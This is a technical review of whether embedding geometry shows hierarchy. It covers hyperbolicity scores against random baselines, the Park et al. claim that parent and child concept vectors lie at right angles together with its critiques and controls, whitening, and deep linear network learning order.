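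*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) applies relative delta to the vectors of prompt tokens, layer by layer. Scores are high in the middle layers and usually drop towards more tree-like values in the final layers. Model size has only a weak effect. Vectors from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model are more tree-like than those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one on some kinds of prompt and less so on others. The drop in the final layers might come from a hierarchy or from vectors that vary in more directions, because the number of directions alone can change the score.

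### Why random points score almost perfectly

Suppose each item is a vector of 2,048 independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. These items have no groups. Each entry of the difference between two vectors has variance 2. The squared distance between the vectors is the sum of the squares of these 2,048 entries, so it has mean 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 and standard deviation √(8 × 2,048) = 128. The distance is therefore about √4,096 = 64, with a standard deviation of about 128 / (2 × 64) = 1.

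So nearly every pair of points is between 61 and 67 apart. In two dimensions, distances for the same kind of data have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Random differences largely average out over thousands of entries, an effect known as distance concentration.

To find the four-point excess, write the squared distance as |x|² + |y|² − 2 x·y, where |x| is the length of x and x·y is the inner product. For distances close to 64, this gives

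d(x, y) ≈ r(x) + r(y) − x·y / 64, where r(x) = 32 + (|x|² − 2,048) / 128.

The first two terms add up to the distance between two points in a star tree, where each point x is joined to the centre by a branch of length r(x), about 32. The last term is an error that no star tree can reproduce. Its standard deviation is √2,048 / 64, or about 0.71, which is small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

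Each of the three sums for a set of four points contains all four branch lengths once, so subtracting one sum from another cancels the branch lengths and leaves only the errors. Each sum contains two errors, with a combined variance of ½ + ½ = 1, so the three sums differ like three independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gap between the largest and the middle of three such draws is 3 / (2√π), or 0.85. The average excess is half of this, about 0.42.

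Doubling the average delta of 0.42 and dividing by the typical distance of 64 gives a relative average delta of 0.013, where 0 is a perfect tree. A star tree fits the points with an average error of less than 1% of the distance, but it has no branches that separate one group from another. Random points in D dimensions have a relative average delta of about 0.60 / √D, so adding dimensions improves the score without adding structure.

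The worst case improves more slowly because it depends on the most extreme set of four points. For 1,000 random points in 2,048 dimensions, a rough estimate puts ordinary relative delta at about 0.1. For random points in only a few hundred dimensions, the same estimate gives 0.17 to 0.26, the range Khrulkov and colleagues found for images, so those image scores do not distinguish a hierarchy from random points.

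The cophenetic correlation avoids this problem because it ignores the average distance and depends only on how the distances differ. When all distances are nearly equal, it measures how well the dendrogram matches the small differences between them. But items at different distances from the centre can still produce a high correlation, as in the star tree.

A similar caution applies to trees of whole models. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models by their outputs. It finds an average four-point defect of 0.015 of the diameter, with a maximum of 0.12 to 0.16, and interprets the average as approximate tree structure. The random points above would score about 0.006 or 0.012 on this scale, depending on whether the defect includes the factor of one half. This does not refute the interpretation, because distances between models may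 involve far fewer effective dimensions than the random points do, and noise would then have a larger defect. But it shows that 0.015 means little without a baseline. The paper uses the number only as a description and does not infer a particular evolutionary mechanism from it.

### Equilateral triangles and short bases

Murtagh's simulations show the same effect for triangles. In 200,000 dimensions, Gaussian data with no groups scored 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96 in successive runs. Scores for random points in a cube and random strings of zeros and ones also approached the maximum as the number of dimensions increased. The table gives results for Gaussian data with no groups and for two well-separated Gaussian groups, each based on 300 sampled triangles.

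| Data | Dimensions | Equilateral | Isosceles, short base | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, 100 points | 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| No groups, 100 points | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| No groups, 100 points | 20,000 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Two groups of 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Two groups of 100 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Two groups of 100 | 20,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

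In 20,000 dimensions, the total score is slightly higher for the data with no groups. The two cases differ in the type of triangle. Without groups, all distances are nearly equal, so the triangles are nearly equilateral. With two groups, three randomly chosen points include members of both groups about three-quarters of the time. Two of the points are then close together and the third is equally far from both, which makes an isosceles triangle with a short base.

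Murtagh interprets these results more positively, arguing that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure that makes clusters easier to find and searches faster. He acknowledges that the equilateral case is trivial. His conclusion is correct if "hierarchical" means only that the distances satisfy the ultrametric inequality, as equal distances do, but it does not support claims about particular hierarchies, such as dogs being nested within mammals.

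The share of short-base triangles is more informative than the total, but two groups side by side produce many such triangles without any nesting. A low total does not rule out groups. When Murtagh simulated four groups with different centres and spreads, the score rose more slowly with dimension.

Rounding can also raise the score. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Fast, Linear Time, m-Adic Hierarchical Clustering for Search and Retrieval*, sampled 2,000 triangles from data on 20,000 chemicals. When values were rounded to one digit, the score was very high, but only 2 of the triangles were isosceles with a short base, compared with 1,062 when values were rounded to two digits. Rounding to one digit had erased differences between distances, which made most of the triangles equilateral.

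### Definitions that agree only in the worst case

Mathematicians also define hyperbolicity through triangles whose sides are the shortest paths between three points. They measure how far a point on one side can be from the other two sides. In a tree this distance is always zero because the sides overlap, whereas a triangle in flat space has an open middle.

In the worst case, the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. If no set of four points has an excess above δ, then no point on a side of a triangle is more than 3δ from the other two sides. Conversely, if no point is more than δ from the other two sides, then no excess is above 2δ. Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, proved that triangles that are thin on average still imply a small average excess, but the converse is false.

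Their counterexample is a network of n hubs, in which a separate path of about 2√n points connects each pair of hubs. Four points chosen at random almost always lie on paths between different hubs. The shortest route between any two of them runs from one point to its nearest hub, along a full path to the other point's nearest hub, and on to the other point. The full path has the same length for every pair, so each distance is a constant plus the two points' distances to their nearest hubs. Distances of this form fit a star-shaped tree exactly, so the excess is zero. But the paths joining any three hubs form a triangle with an open middle, which grows wider as n increases.

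Gilbert and Yim apply the same distinction to Gaussian points. They scale the data so that distances approach √2 as the number of dimensions grows. The average excess then approaches zero, but the triangles stay fat, with the midpoints of their sides about √2/2 apart. They warn that a researcher who computed a small delta for such points might wrongly conclude that they came from a hyperbolic space. Their argument gives no rate of convergence, but the calculation above suggests that relative average delta falls in proportion to 1 / √D.

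They also prove that, for random networks, the average excess is at most twice the standard deviation of the distances. The proof uses only the spread of the distances, not how they fit together, so it also works for other randomly drawn points. Anything that makes distances more alike can therefore lower the score.

Rescaling the distances can change the score even when it preserves their order. In *Poincaré Glove*, Țifrea, Bécigneul and Ganea (2018) used eight formulas to convert counts of which words occur together in Wikipedia into distances. All eight put the pairs of words in the same order from nearest to farthest, but the score, twice the average delta divided by the average distance, ranged from 0.0034 to 0.90 depending on the formula. Replacing distances with their square roots roughly halved the score, from 0.081 to 0.041. This is expected if the distances are concentrated around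 one value, because taking square roots roughly halves small relative differences.

Țifrea and colleagues took the low values as a reason to represent words in hyperbolic space. The choice had practical support, since the word vectors they trained that way outperformed ordinary ones on most of their tests. But we can't judge how tree-like the words are from the score alone, because it changes more than 200-fold with the formula.

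### What a low average guarantees

A low average delta does guarantee that some tree fits well. Chatterjee and Sloman (2019), in *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz*, proved that the average error of the best tree becomes small when average hyperbolicity does, but their proof gave no usable rate. Yim (2026), in *A Quantitative Tree-Likeness Bound from Average Hyperbolicity*, supplied one:

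tree error ≤ 2.8512 × (b² × H)^(1/3)

The bound is about similarities s(x, y) between 0 and b. The tree error is the smallest average difference between these similarities and those of any tree. In a rooted tree, the similarity of two items is the length of path they share from the root, so x and y must be at least as similar as the weaker of their links to any third item z. H is the average shortfall from this rule:

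H = average of max(0, min(s(x, z), s(y, z)) − s(x, y))

Yim's proof builds a tree from a random list of reference points. At each similarity threshold, every item joins the first reference point on the list that is similar enough to it. Groups formed at higher thresholds subdivide those formed at lower ones. The proof traces most mistakes to triples that break the rule above. The number of such triples, averaged over all thresholds, depends only on H.

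The bound is too loose for most practical uses. It guarantees an average error below 10% of b only when H is below about 0.00004 × b. For 1,000 of the random points above, with similarity defined as the largest distance minus the pair's distance, b is about 69 and H is about 0.24. The bound allows an average error of about 30, but a tree that puts every pair 64 apart has an average error of only 0.8. Yim also shows that the exponent of 1/3 cannot be raised above 1/2, and leaves open whether 1/2 is possible.

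The classical guarantee for ordinary delta, which Houedry and colleagues state, is even weaker at this scale. It limits the error in the distance between any two items to 2 × delta × log₂(n − 2), where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and a relative delta of 0.2, the bound allows an error of twice the diameter.

Researchers can avoid these bounds by fitting a tree and measuring the error directly. Yim and Gilbert did this in *Fitting trees to ℓ₁-hyperbolic distances* (2024) and concluded that many commonly used data sets, especially in graph neural network research, are quite far from tree-like.

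Even a perfect fit would not prove that there are nested groups. Chen and colleagues report that, when distance is the number of links between two items, a network has a delta of zero exactly when it consists of cliques connected in a tree pattern. A clique is a set of items that are all directly linked. A single clique therefore has a delta of zero but, like a star tree, has no groups within it. A claim about nesting needs evidence about the tree's shape.

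### Matched noise and internal branches

The most useful fix is to score random data the same way as the real data. Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er did this in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) for networks trained on DNA sequences. They sampled 1,000 vectors from the final layer, used a fixed base point and averaged over 10 runs. Relative delta ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 across 43 data sets. They initially describe all these values as closer to 0 than to 1, but 0.50 is close to the Euclidean maximum of 0.59.

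They also showed by simulation that delta falls as the number of dimensions increases in flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces, and called this "emergent hyperbolicity". They therefore compared each data set with Gaussian points of the same dimension. Delta values were significantly lower than for the Gaussian points in 25 of the 43 data sets. In a separate test on three DNA language models, two had lower values than their baselines and the third, NT-500M human, had higher values.

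This is much stronger evidence than a raw score, but it has limitations. The significance test treats delta values as independent, but they all come from the same 1,000 points, so it probably overstates the evidence. Khan and colleagues also take the excess at the worst third point for each pair of points and then average over pairs, rather than taking a plain average of the excess, so their averages of 0.08 to 0.27 cannot be compared with the 0.013 above. Relative delta only weakly predicted which tasks benefited from a hyperbolic network, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.21 for two designs.

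Matching the number of dimensions is not enough, because a network's vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The covariance matrix records this variation. If its eigenvalues, the variances along its main directions, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then distances concentrate as they would in a space with this many equal dimensions:

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Murtagh cites work by Ahn and collaborators, who showed that points become approximately equally far apart as the effective dimension grows without limit. Suppose that vectors of 2,048 numbers have an effective dimension of 50. Random data with the same covariance would have a relative average delta of about 0.60 / √50, or 0.085, whereas random data with equal variance in all directions would have one of about 0.013. A measured value of 0.05 would therefore indicate a better tree fit than the first kind of random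 data but a worse fit than the second.

A suitable baseline therefore uses the same number of random vectors as real ones, with the same covariance, distance measure, sampling and normalisation. The number of vectors matters because larger sets contain more extreme groups of four. Shuffling the words among the vectors cannot serve as a baseline, because delta is calculated from the vectors alone and would not change.

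The matched baseline has two weaknesses. Real hierarchy can contribute to the covariance, since a large gap between animals and plants creates a direction of high variance. The random data have the same high-variance direction, so real vectors that fail to beat them may still be hierarchical. Vectors without any hierarchy can also beat the baseline, for example if a few are unusually long and increase the diameter.

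The shape of the fitted tree can help with the second problem. In an additive tree, internal branches separate at least two items from at least two others, and every other branch leads to a single item. A star has no internal branches, so their share of the total branch length is zero. In the ultrametric tree of dog, cat, eagle and oak, the branches to the items have lengths 1, 1, 2 and 4 and the internal branch has length 1, so the share is 1/9, or 11%.

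The share of a fitted tree's length that lies in internal branches shrinks as items are added, because each new item brings its own branch. In Murtagh's example of two groups in 20,000 dimensions, points in different groups are about 1,428 apart, and points in the same group are about 200 apart. The fitted tree has 200 branches of length 100 and one internal branch of length 1,228, so only 6% of its length is internal. Weighting each branch by the number of pairs whose path crosses it gives a more sensible result. About half of all pairs cross the internal branch, so it accounts for 75% of the average distance.

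Noise also produces some internal branch length, because a tree-fitting program can turn small random differences into short branches. For four of the random points in 2,048 dimensions, the best-fitting tree has an internal branch of about 0.6 on average, or half a percent of its total length. Larger sets need their own baseline, which can be computed by fitting trees to the matched random data and measuring the internal branches' share of total length. Determining whether a particular branch is longer than chance would produce requires a separate significance test for that split.

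## Is the right angle between parent and child concepts a fact about the model?

Tree-fit scores summarise many distances in one number. Park and colleagues tested a more specific idea, the sum claim, which says that a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a part at a right angle to it. Their paper appeared at a 2024 interpretability workshop, and the final version appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. Critics showed that nonsense categories and untrained vectors give much the same pictures. The final version includes controls that answer part of this criticism. The controls show that words in a category share something in the model, but they don't show that the model keeps the added part at a right angle to the parent's vector.

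### Where the prediction comes from

Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by its effect when added to the model's final state. Adding the animal vector must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different kinds of animal, such as mammals and birds, or affecting unrelated matters such as the language of the text.

Adding a vector v changes the logarithm of the odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), where γ is the unembedding vector. If v represents "animal", adding it should not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of any animal against another, so all animal words must have exactly the same inner product with v. All other words must share a second, lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The researchers expect the values in a trained model to cluster around these two levels rather than match them exactly.

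Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives a vector that favours mammals over other animals. The animal vector must not affect that contrast, so the theory places the two at a right angle. The paper derives four predictions of this kind:

- animal is at a right angle to (mammal − animal);
- animal is at a right angle to (bird − mammal);
- (animal − plant) is at a right angle to (bird − mammal);
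- (mammal − animal) is at a right angle to (dog − mammal).

### Whitening and the choice of angles

A model's outputs do not determine these angles. If someone multiplies every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and makes the matching change to the final state, every probability stays the same, but the angles between the unembedding vectors change. A claim about right angles therefore needs a choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues choose them by whitening:

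g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − mean of γ)

The mean and covariance come from the whole vocabulary, with every token counted equally. Whitening subtracts the mean, then shrinks the directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot and stretches those in which it varies little, so that the variance is 1 in every direction.

Suppose vectors have two coordinates, uncorrelated across the vocabulary, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Two concepts at (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), two vectors at a right angle. Whitening can also remove a right angle. The vectors (10, 1) and (−1, 10) are at a right angle before whitening and have a cosine of 0.70 afterwards.

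In real networks the change is large. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured it in image networks. The "hierarchy" in the title is the ranking of directions by variance, not a hierarchy of concepts. In one of the networks, CLIP ViT-L/14, the 95 leading directions out of 768 carried about two-thirds of the vectors' squared length before whitening. Whitening gives every direction an equal share, so those 95 then carry 12%.

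Researchers use one whitening matrix for every concept in the model, so they cannot adjust it for each parent-child pair. Right angles across hundreds of pairs would still need an explanation, which might lie in the model or in how researchers estimate the vectors.

### From word lists to concept vectors

Park and colleagues started from WordNet's lists of words for each concept. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the forms that are single tokens. They then estimated each concept's vector with a version of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups. If m is the average whitened vector of the concept's words and C is the covariance among those words, the estimate is:

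u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖, and then ℓ = (u·m) u

The first formula starts from the average and gives less weight to directions in which the concept's word vectors vary more. The second sets the vector's length to the average word's component along u. Most concepts have far fewer words than the model has dimensions, so C has no ordinary inverse. The researchers used a shrinkage estimate of C, which pulls a noisy covariance towards a simpler one, and a generalised inverse.

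They did this for 957 noun and verb concepts in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and repeated the noun analysis in LLaMA-3-8B. In one test, they estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and checked it on the remaining 30%. The predicted value was 1 for the concept's words and 0 for other words. Most held-out words were near 1, and random words were near 0. In another test, the cosine between each parent vector and the matching (child − parent) vector was close to 0 across the hierarchy, as predicted.

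Held-out words are needed because, with 2,048 dimensions and a few hundred words, there is almost always some direction along which all the words reach exactly the same distance, even if they have nothing in common. A tight cluster of the words used for fitting is therefore no evidence of a concept. Randomly reassigning the vectors among the words reduced the held-out words' distance along the fitted direction to about 0. This is evidence that the real vectors have directions for animal, plant and similar concepts, though "dogs" is an easy test word if "dog" was used for fitting.

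### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and Schoots (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on two new sets of words. The first set grouped emotions under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. The second had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each, and one category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". An earlier, shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, used the same word sets.

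Both sets gave pictures much like those for animals. Joy words spread around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values. The nonsense categories appeared at right angles to their invented parent. The critics also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones, and the animal categories still showed the same geometry. They concluded that whitening and high dimension alone produce the right angles.

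The argument starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. If we ignore the centring step, whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long. With six tokens, a to f, we can call the first three "bleggs", the others "rubes", and the first token a "lant", a made-up kind of blegg. If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, blegg is (a + b + c)/3 and lant is a. When the token vectors have length 1, the inner product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and so is the inner product of blegg with itself. So (lant − blegg) is exactly perpendicular to blegg, for any such model and any language.

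Gemma has about 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that invented hierarchies should therefore approximately satisfy the predictions.

The plots are weak evidence for either side. A commenter on the post noticed that every mammal word also helps determine the animal direction, so mammals must score highly on both the mammal and animal directions. The commenter also found that the original code appears to compute the vertical axis by removing the mammal vector's component along the animal direction, which would make the axes perpendicular for any data.

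### The reply and the new controls

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. On emotions, he replied that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for random vectors. Under the theory, siblings such as joy and sadness should have a positive cosine because they share the vector of their parent, emotion. The critics expected a negative value because they assumed that opposites should point in opposite directions, which the theory does not require.

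Park also computed the cosine between sadness and (sadness − joy), which was 0.68. This is close to the value expected for two unrelated vectors. If p and q are perpendicular and equally long, the angle between p and (p − q) is 45 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.71.

The same arithmetic shows how far the argument from high dimension reaches. Suppose that the vectors for animal, mammal, bird and plant were unrelated random vectors of equal length:

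- Animal would still be nearly perpendicular to (bird − mammal), and (animal − plant) to (bird − mammal). High dimension alone can explain these two predictions.
- The cosine between animal and (mammal − animal) would be about −0.71.
- In a chain of three unrelated concepts, the cosine between the two successive differences would be about −0.5.

Park and colleagues made this comparison in the final version of their paper by replacing each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were then far from 0 for both parent-child pairs and chains of three, so high dimension alone does not explain their main result.

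Another control kept the word lists but shuffled the vectors among the words. The shuffled "mammal" list then held the vectors of unrelated words, all of which also belonged to the shuffled "animal" list, and the right angle was still there. The paper acknowledges that the critics were right that the method gives a right angle between nested lists even when the lists have no meaning.

In the last control, the researchers broke the nesting by drawing a random 70% of the tokens separately for each concept and estimating its vector from those. A token in the mammal sample might then be missing from the animal sample. The cosines for shuffled vectors moved from 0 to around −0.2, while those for real vectors stayed close to 0. The researchers concluded that the right angle reflects the meaning of the words. For random vectors in this space, −0.2 is about nine standard deviations from 0, so chance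 does not explain the difference.

### Why nested lists give a right angle

A short calculation explains both results. It replaces the discriminant analysis in the researchers' estimator with plain averages, and it assumes that the shuffled token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Park and colleagues make a similar simplification in their appendix, arguing that their estimates resemble averages.

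Let the parent have n tokens and the child have m of those n. The parent vector p is the sum of its n token vectors divided by n, and the child vector c is the sum of its m token vectors divided by m. Only a token's product with itself contributes to an inner product, so:

- p·p = n × (1/n)² = 1/n
- c·p = m × (1/m) × (1/n) = 1/n

The two are equal, so (c − p)·p = 0. The child's size cancels out, and its meaning never enters.

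Now suppose we draw 70% of each list independently. The parent vector averages 0.7n tokens, so p·p rises to 1/(0.7n), or 1.43/n. The child sample has 0.7m tokens, of which on average 70%, or 0.49m, are also in the parent sample. The inner product of child and parent is then 0.49m / (0.7m × 0.7n), which is still 1/n. So (c − p)·p is now −0.43/n, because the parent sample overlaps completely with itself but only partly with the child sample.

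To turn this into a cosine, divide by the lengths of p and (c − p). If the child has half of the parent's tokens, those lengths are 1.20/√n and 1.51/√n, and the cosine is −0.24. This is close to the value of about −0.2 that the researchers report. The result depends on how much of the parent the child covers:

| Child's share of the parent's tokens | Expected cosine for shuffled vectors |
|---|---|
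| 80% | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.24 |
| 25% | −0.16 |
| 10% | −0.10 |

Real vectors show little of this shift if the words in a category share part of their vectors. Suppose an animal list has 200 words, half of them mammals. In each word's vector, 5% of the squared length is common to all animals, another 5% is common to the word's half of the list, and the remaining 90% is unique to the word. The expected cosine is then −0.04 instead of −0.24. The shared parts hardly change from one sample to another, so the estimated vectors nearly match those from the full lists, where nesting already brings the cosine to about 0.

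The control therefore shows that the concept vectors are stable from sample to sample. This stability is a fact about the model, since shuffled vectors lack it. But a model would also pass this test if it merely represented animal words similarly and had no mechanism for keeping "animal" separate from "mammal, given animal".

Even the resemblance may partly be between forms of the same word, because the lists contain several forms of the same word. Suppose that every word appears in four forms with identical vectors, such as "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs", and that the vectors for different animals have nothing in common. A sample that leaves out "dog" will usually still contain another form of the word. The expected cosine for a child with half the parent's tokens is then −0.09, so word forms alone could account for more than half of the gap between shuffled and real vectors. Sampling each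 word together with all its forms would show how much of the gap they explain.

The right angle still measures whether c·p equals p·p, that is, whether the average mammal lies exactly as far along the animal direction as the average animal. This could be false of a real model. People regard some animals as more typical than others, and a model might place mammals further along the animal direction than insects. The right angle would then fail for both mammals and insects.

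With plain averages, however, such failures must cancel. The average animal is the weighted average of the average mammal, the average bird and so on, so if one group lies further along the parent's direction than the parent does, another must fall short. If the children together make up the whole parent, the values of (c − p)·p, weighted by the size of each child, add up to zero for any vectors. An average close to 0 across the hierarchy is therefore uninformative, but the spread of the individual values could distinguish one model from another.

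### What adding the vectors to the model shows

In an intervention experiment, Park and colleagues took the vector for a contrast between two parent concepts, scaled it to a standard length, and added it to the model's final state. They then recorded the change in log odds between pairs of words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change over all pairs.

| Vector added | Shift between words for those two concepts | Child concepts compared | Shift between words for the child concepts |
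|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 in log-odds multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the average odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change. This looks like causal evidence that the parent vector does not affect the child concepts.

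But the intervention takes place at the model's last step, so its effect can be calculated without running the model. The shift in log odds between two words is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between their whitened vectors, and the paper notes that this shift is the same for every text. The table therefore restates the geometry in log odds and does not test it independently.

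The researchers also estimated these vectors from the full word lists, without holding any words out. In the calculation with perpendicular token vectors, adding (animal − plant) raises every animal word by the same amount and lowers every plant word by the same amount, so the relative odds of mammal and reptile words stay exactly the same. The same would happen with "bleggs" and "lants".

The standard deviations are more informative than the means. After whitening, the vocabulary has a variance of 1 in every direction. Adding any vector of length 1, even a random one, would therefore shift the log odds of two random words by an amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The shifts for the child concepts in the table have means near 0 and standard deviations of 1.14 to 1.54, which is close to what a random vector would produce. The side effects on individual words are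 considerable, since a shift of 1.22 changes the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by a factor of 3.4.

A stronger test would use held-out words, compare real vectors with shuffled ones, and check the text the model generates. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried something close to the last check in *When Language Representations Interact*, where they applied the same framework to eight languages. Adding a vector for a language contrast, such as English to French, shifted the log odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the generated text.

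### Is whitening necessary, harmful or irrelevant?

The right angle depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parent and (child − parent) were no longer close to 0. Two later studies were less favourable to whitening, partly because they measured different things.

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found that whitening distorts meaning. They used a survey in which people rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each of 28 scales, they computed a direction from ten pairs of antonyms and measured how far each of 301 words lay along it. The correlations between these positions and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20%.

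Kozlowski and colleagues explain this by saying that people's ratings overlap, since people also tend to call soft things kind, and that whitening removes this overlap from the vectors. They tested whether the overlap affects the model by shifting a word's input vector along one scale and asking the model about another. Shifting "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. The closer two directions were before whitening, the larger the side effect, up to about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. Unlike the log-odds table, this experiment ran the whole model, and it suggests that the unwhitened angles carry information about behaviour that whitening discards. However, it used scales between opposites, not parent–child pairs.

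In the other study, the particular directions that whitening uses made no difference. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tried to carry concept vectors from one language to another using the rotation that best aligns the two sets. They did this with and without whitening in 17 models and four language pairs. They also tested fake whitening matrices, which stretch and shrink vectors by the same amounts as the real ones but in random directions. Real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and fake whitening did so in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95).

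These three results are compatible. In the same model, whitening can be necessary for right angles, harmful for predicting human ratings and useless for translation. The dispute lacks a fake-whitening test on parent and child concepts. If whitening in random directions gave equally good right angles, the result would not depend on the real directions of the vocabulary's variance.

Acharya and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that the geometry of unembedding vectors holds in the rest of the model. In the four models where they made the comparison, differences between unembedding vectors lay mainly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot. Concept vectors from internal activations tended towards directions where the vocabulary varies little, more so than random vectors in 13 of 17 models. Whitening shrinks high-variance directions and stretches low-variance ones, so it would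 affect the same concept very differently in the unembedding vectors and in the activations.

### Simplices and siblings

Park and colleagues also report that the categories under a parent form a simplex, the general name for a triangle, a tetrahedron and their counterparts in higher dimensions. Mammal, bird and fish, for example, form a triangle. Golechha and colleagues found the same shape for nonsense categories and for untrained vectors. Their objection is correct here, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and any four that are not in one plane form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, a handful of points will form a simplex unless they are specially arranged.

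Park answered that the contribution is to give concept vectors a length, which makes it possible to talk about such shapes. Park added that the theory also predicts that each category's words gather at its corner. This prediction could prove false, but the published plots cannot test it because they show the same words that determined the corners.

Marinov and colleagues found that English, German, Dutch and Swedish form a tetrahedron that is roughly perpendicular to a vector for the Germanic family. The family's word list contains the lists of its four languages, and this nesting would produce that angle too. The researchers accept that whitening in high dimensions can make most pairs of concepts look perpendicular, and they focus on the pairs that do not. These exceptions mostly involve related languages, a pattern that neither high dimension nor whitening would produce. Some exceptions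 have a more superficial source. For example, German overlaps with capital letters because it capitalises its nouns.

The critics' objection about scope also still holds. Every concept in the framework needs a list of single tokens, and Golechha and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to write such a list for sycophancy or truthfulness. The right angle between animal and mammal therefore helps little with the concepts that matter most for monitoring a model.

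The best evidence of hierarchy in the final version is the similarity between siblings. Park and colleagues compared all the noun vectors with one another and found that the cosines follow WordNet, with high values between parents and children and between siblings such as mammal and bird. After shuffling, parents and children remained similar because their word lists are nested, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. The mammal and bird lists share few words, so neither nested lists nor different forms of the same word can explain why their vectors are similar in the real model.

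The objection doesn't undermine this similarity, but the similarity supports the claim that related concepts group together, not the claim about right angles. It also doesn't establish the cause, since Nava and Wyart derive both the grouping and the approximate right angles from how often words occur together in text.

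## Could something simpler than a stored hierarchy produce the same pattern?

Gemma may have similar vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird because it stores and uses a hierarchy, but there are two simpler explanations. The training text may have hierarchical statistics, which any model that fits the text will reproduce. Or the concepts may be arranged some other way, such as along a line, that resembles a tree in the usual tests.

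### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

A network can develop a hierarchical arrangement without any part designed for the purpose. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, proved this for a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output ŷ is a prediction of the item's properties:

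ŷ = W₂ W₁ x

Training changes both weight tables, W₁ and W₂, in small steps that reduce the squared error of the predictions.

What the network learns depends on which items have which properties. Singular value decomposition splits a table of items and properties into patterns, such as a contrast between animals and plants. Each pattern has a singular value s, which measures its strength in the data. If the weights start out small and random, the time needed to learn a pattern is about

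t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the unit of time and ε is the pattern's small initial strength in the network.

In this example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. The table gives the learning times for τ = 1 and ε = 0.001. The last column is for a shallow network, which has a single weight matrix and learns in time t = τ × ln(s / ε).

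| Pattern | Singular value | Time, deep network | Time, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, and oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

In the deep network, each of the two weight matrices grows at a rate proportional to the other's size. The network therefore learns each pattern slowly at first and then quickly, and it finishes learning the strongest pattern first. The shallow network learns all the patterns at about the same time.

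Learning in this order causes temporary mistakes. Once the deep network has learned what all four items share, it predicts flying for the salmon with a strength of 0.25, because one of the four items flies. After it separates animals from plants, the prediction rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals flies. The prediction falls to 0 only when the network separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

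They also generated data from a larger tree by passing each property down the branches, with a small chance that it would change on each branch. The main patterns in these data followed the branches, and broader distinctions had larger singular values, so the deep network learned them first. The order of learning depends on the strength of the patterns, and broader patterns are usually but not always stronger. If categories at a middle level tend to have opposite properties, the network can learn the split between them before a broader one.

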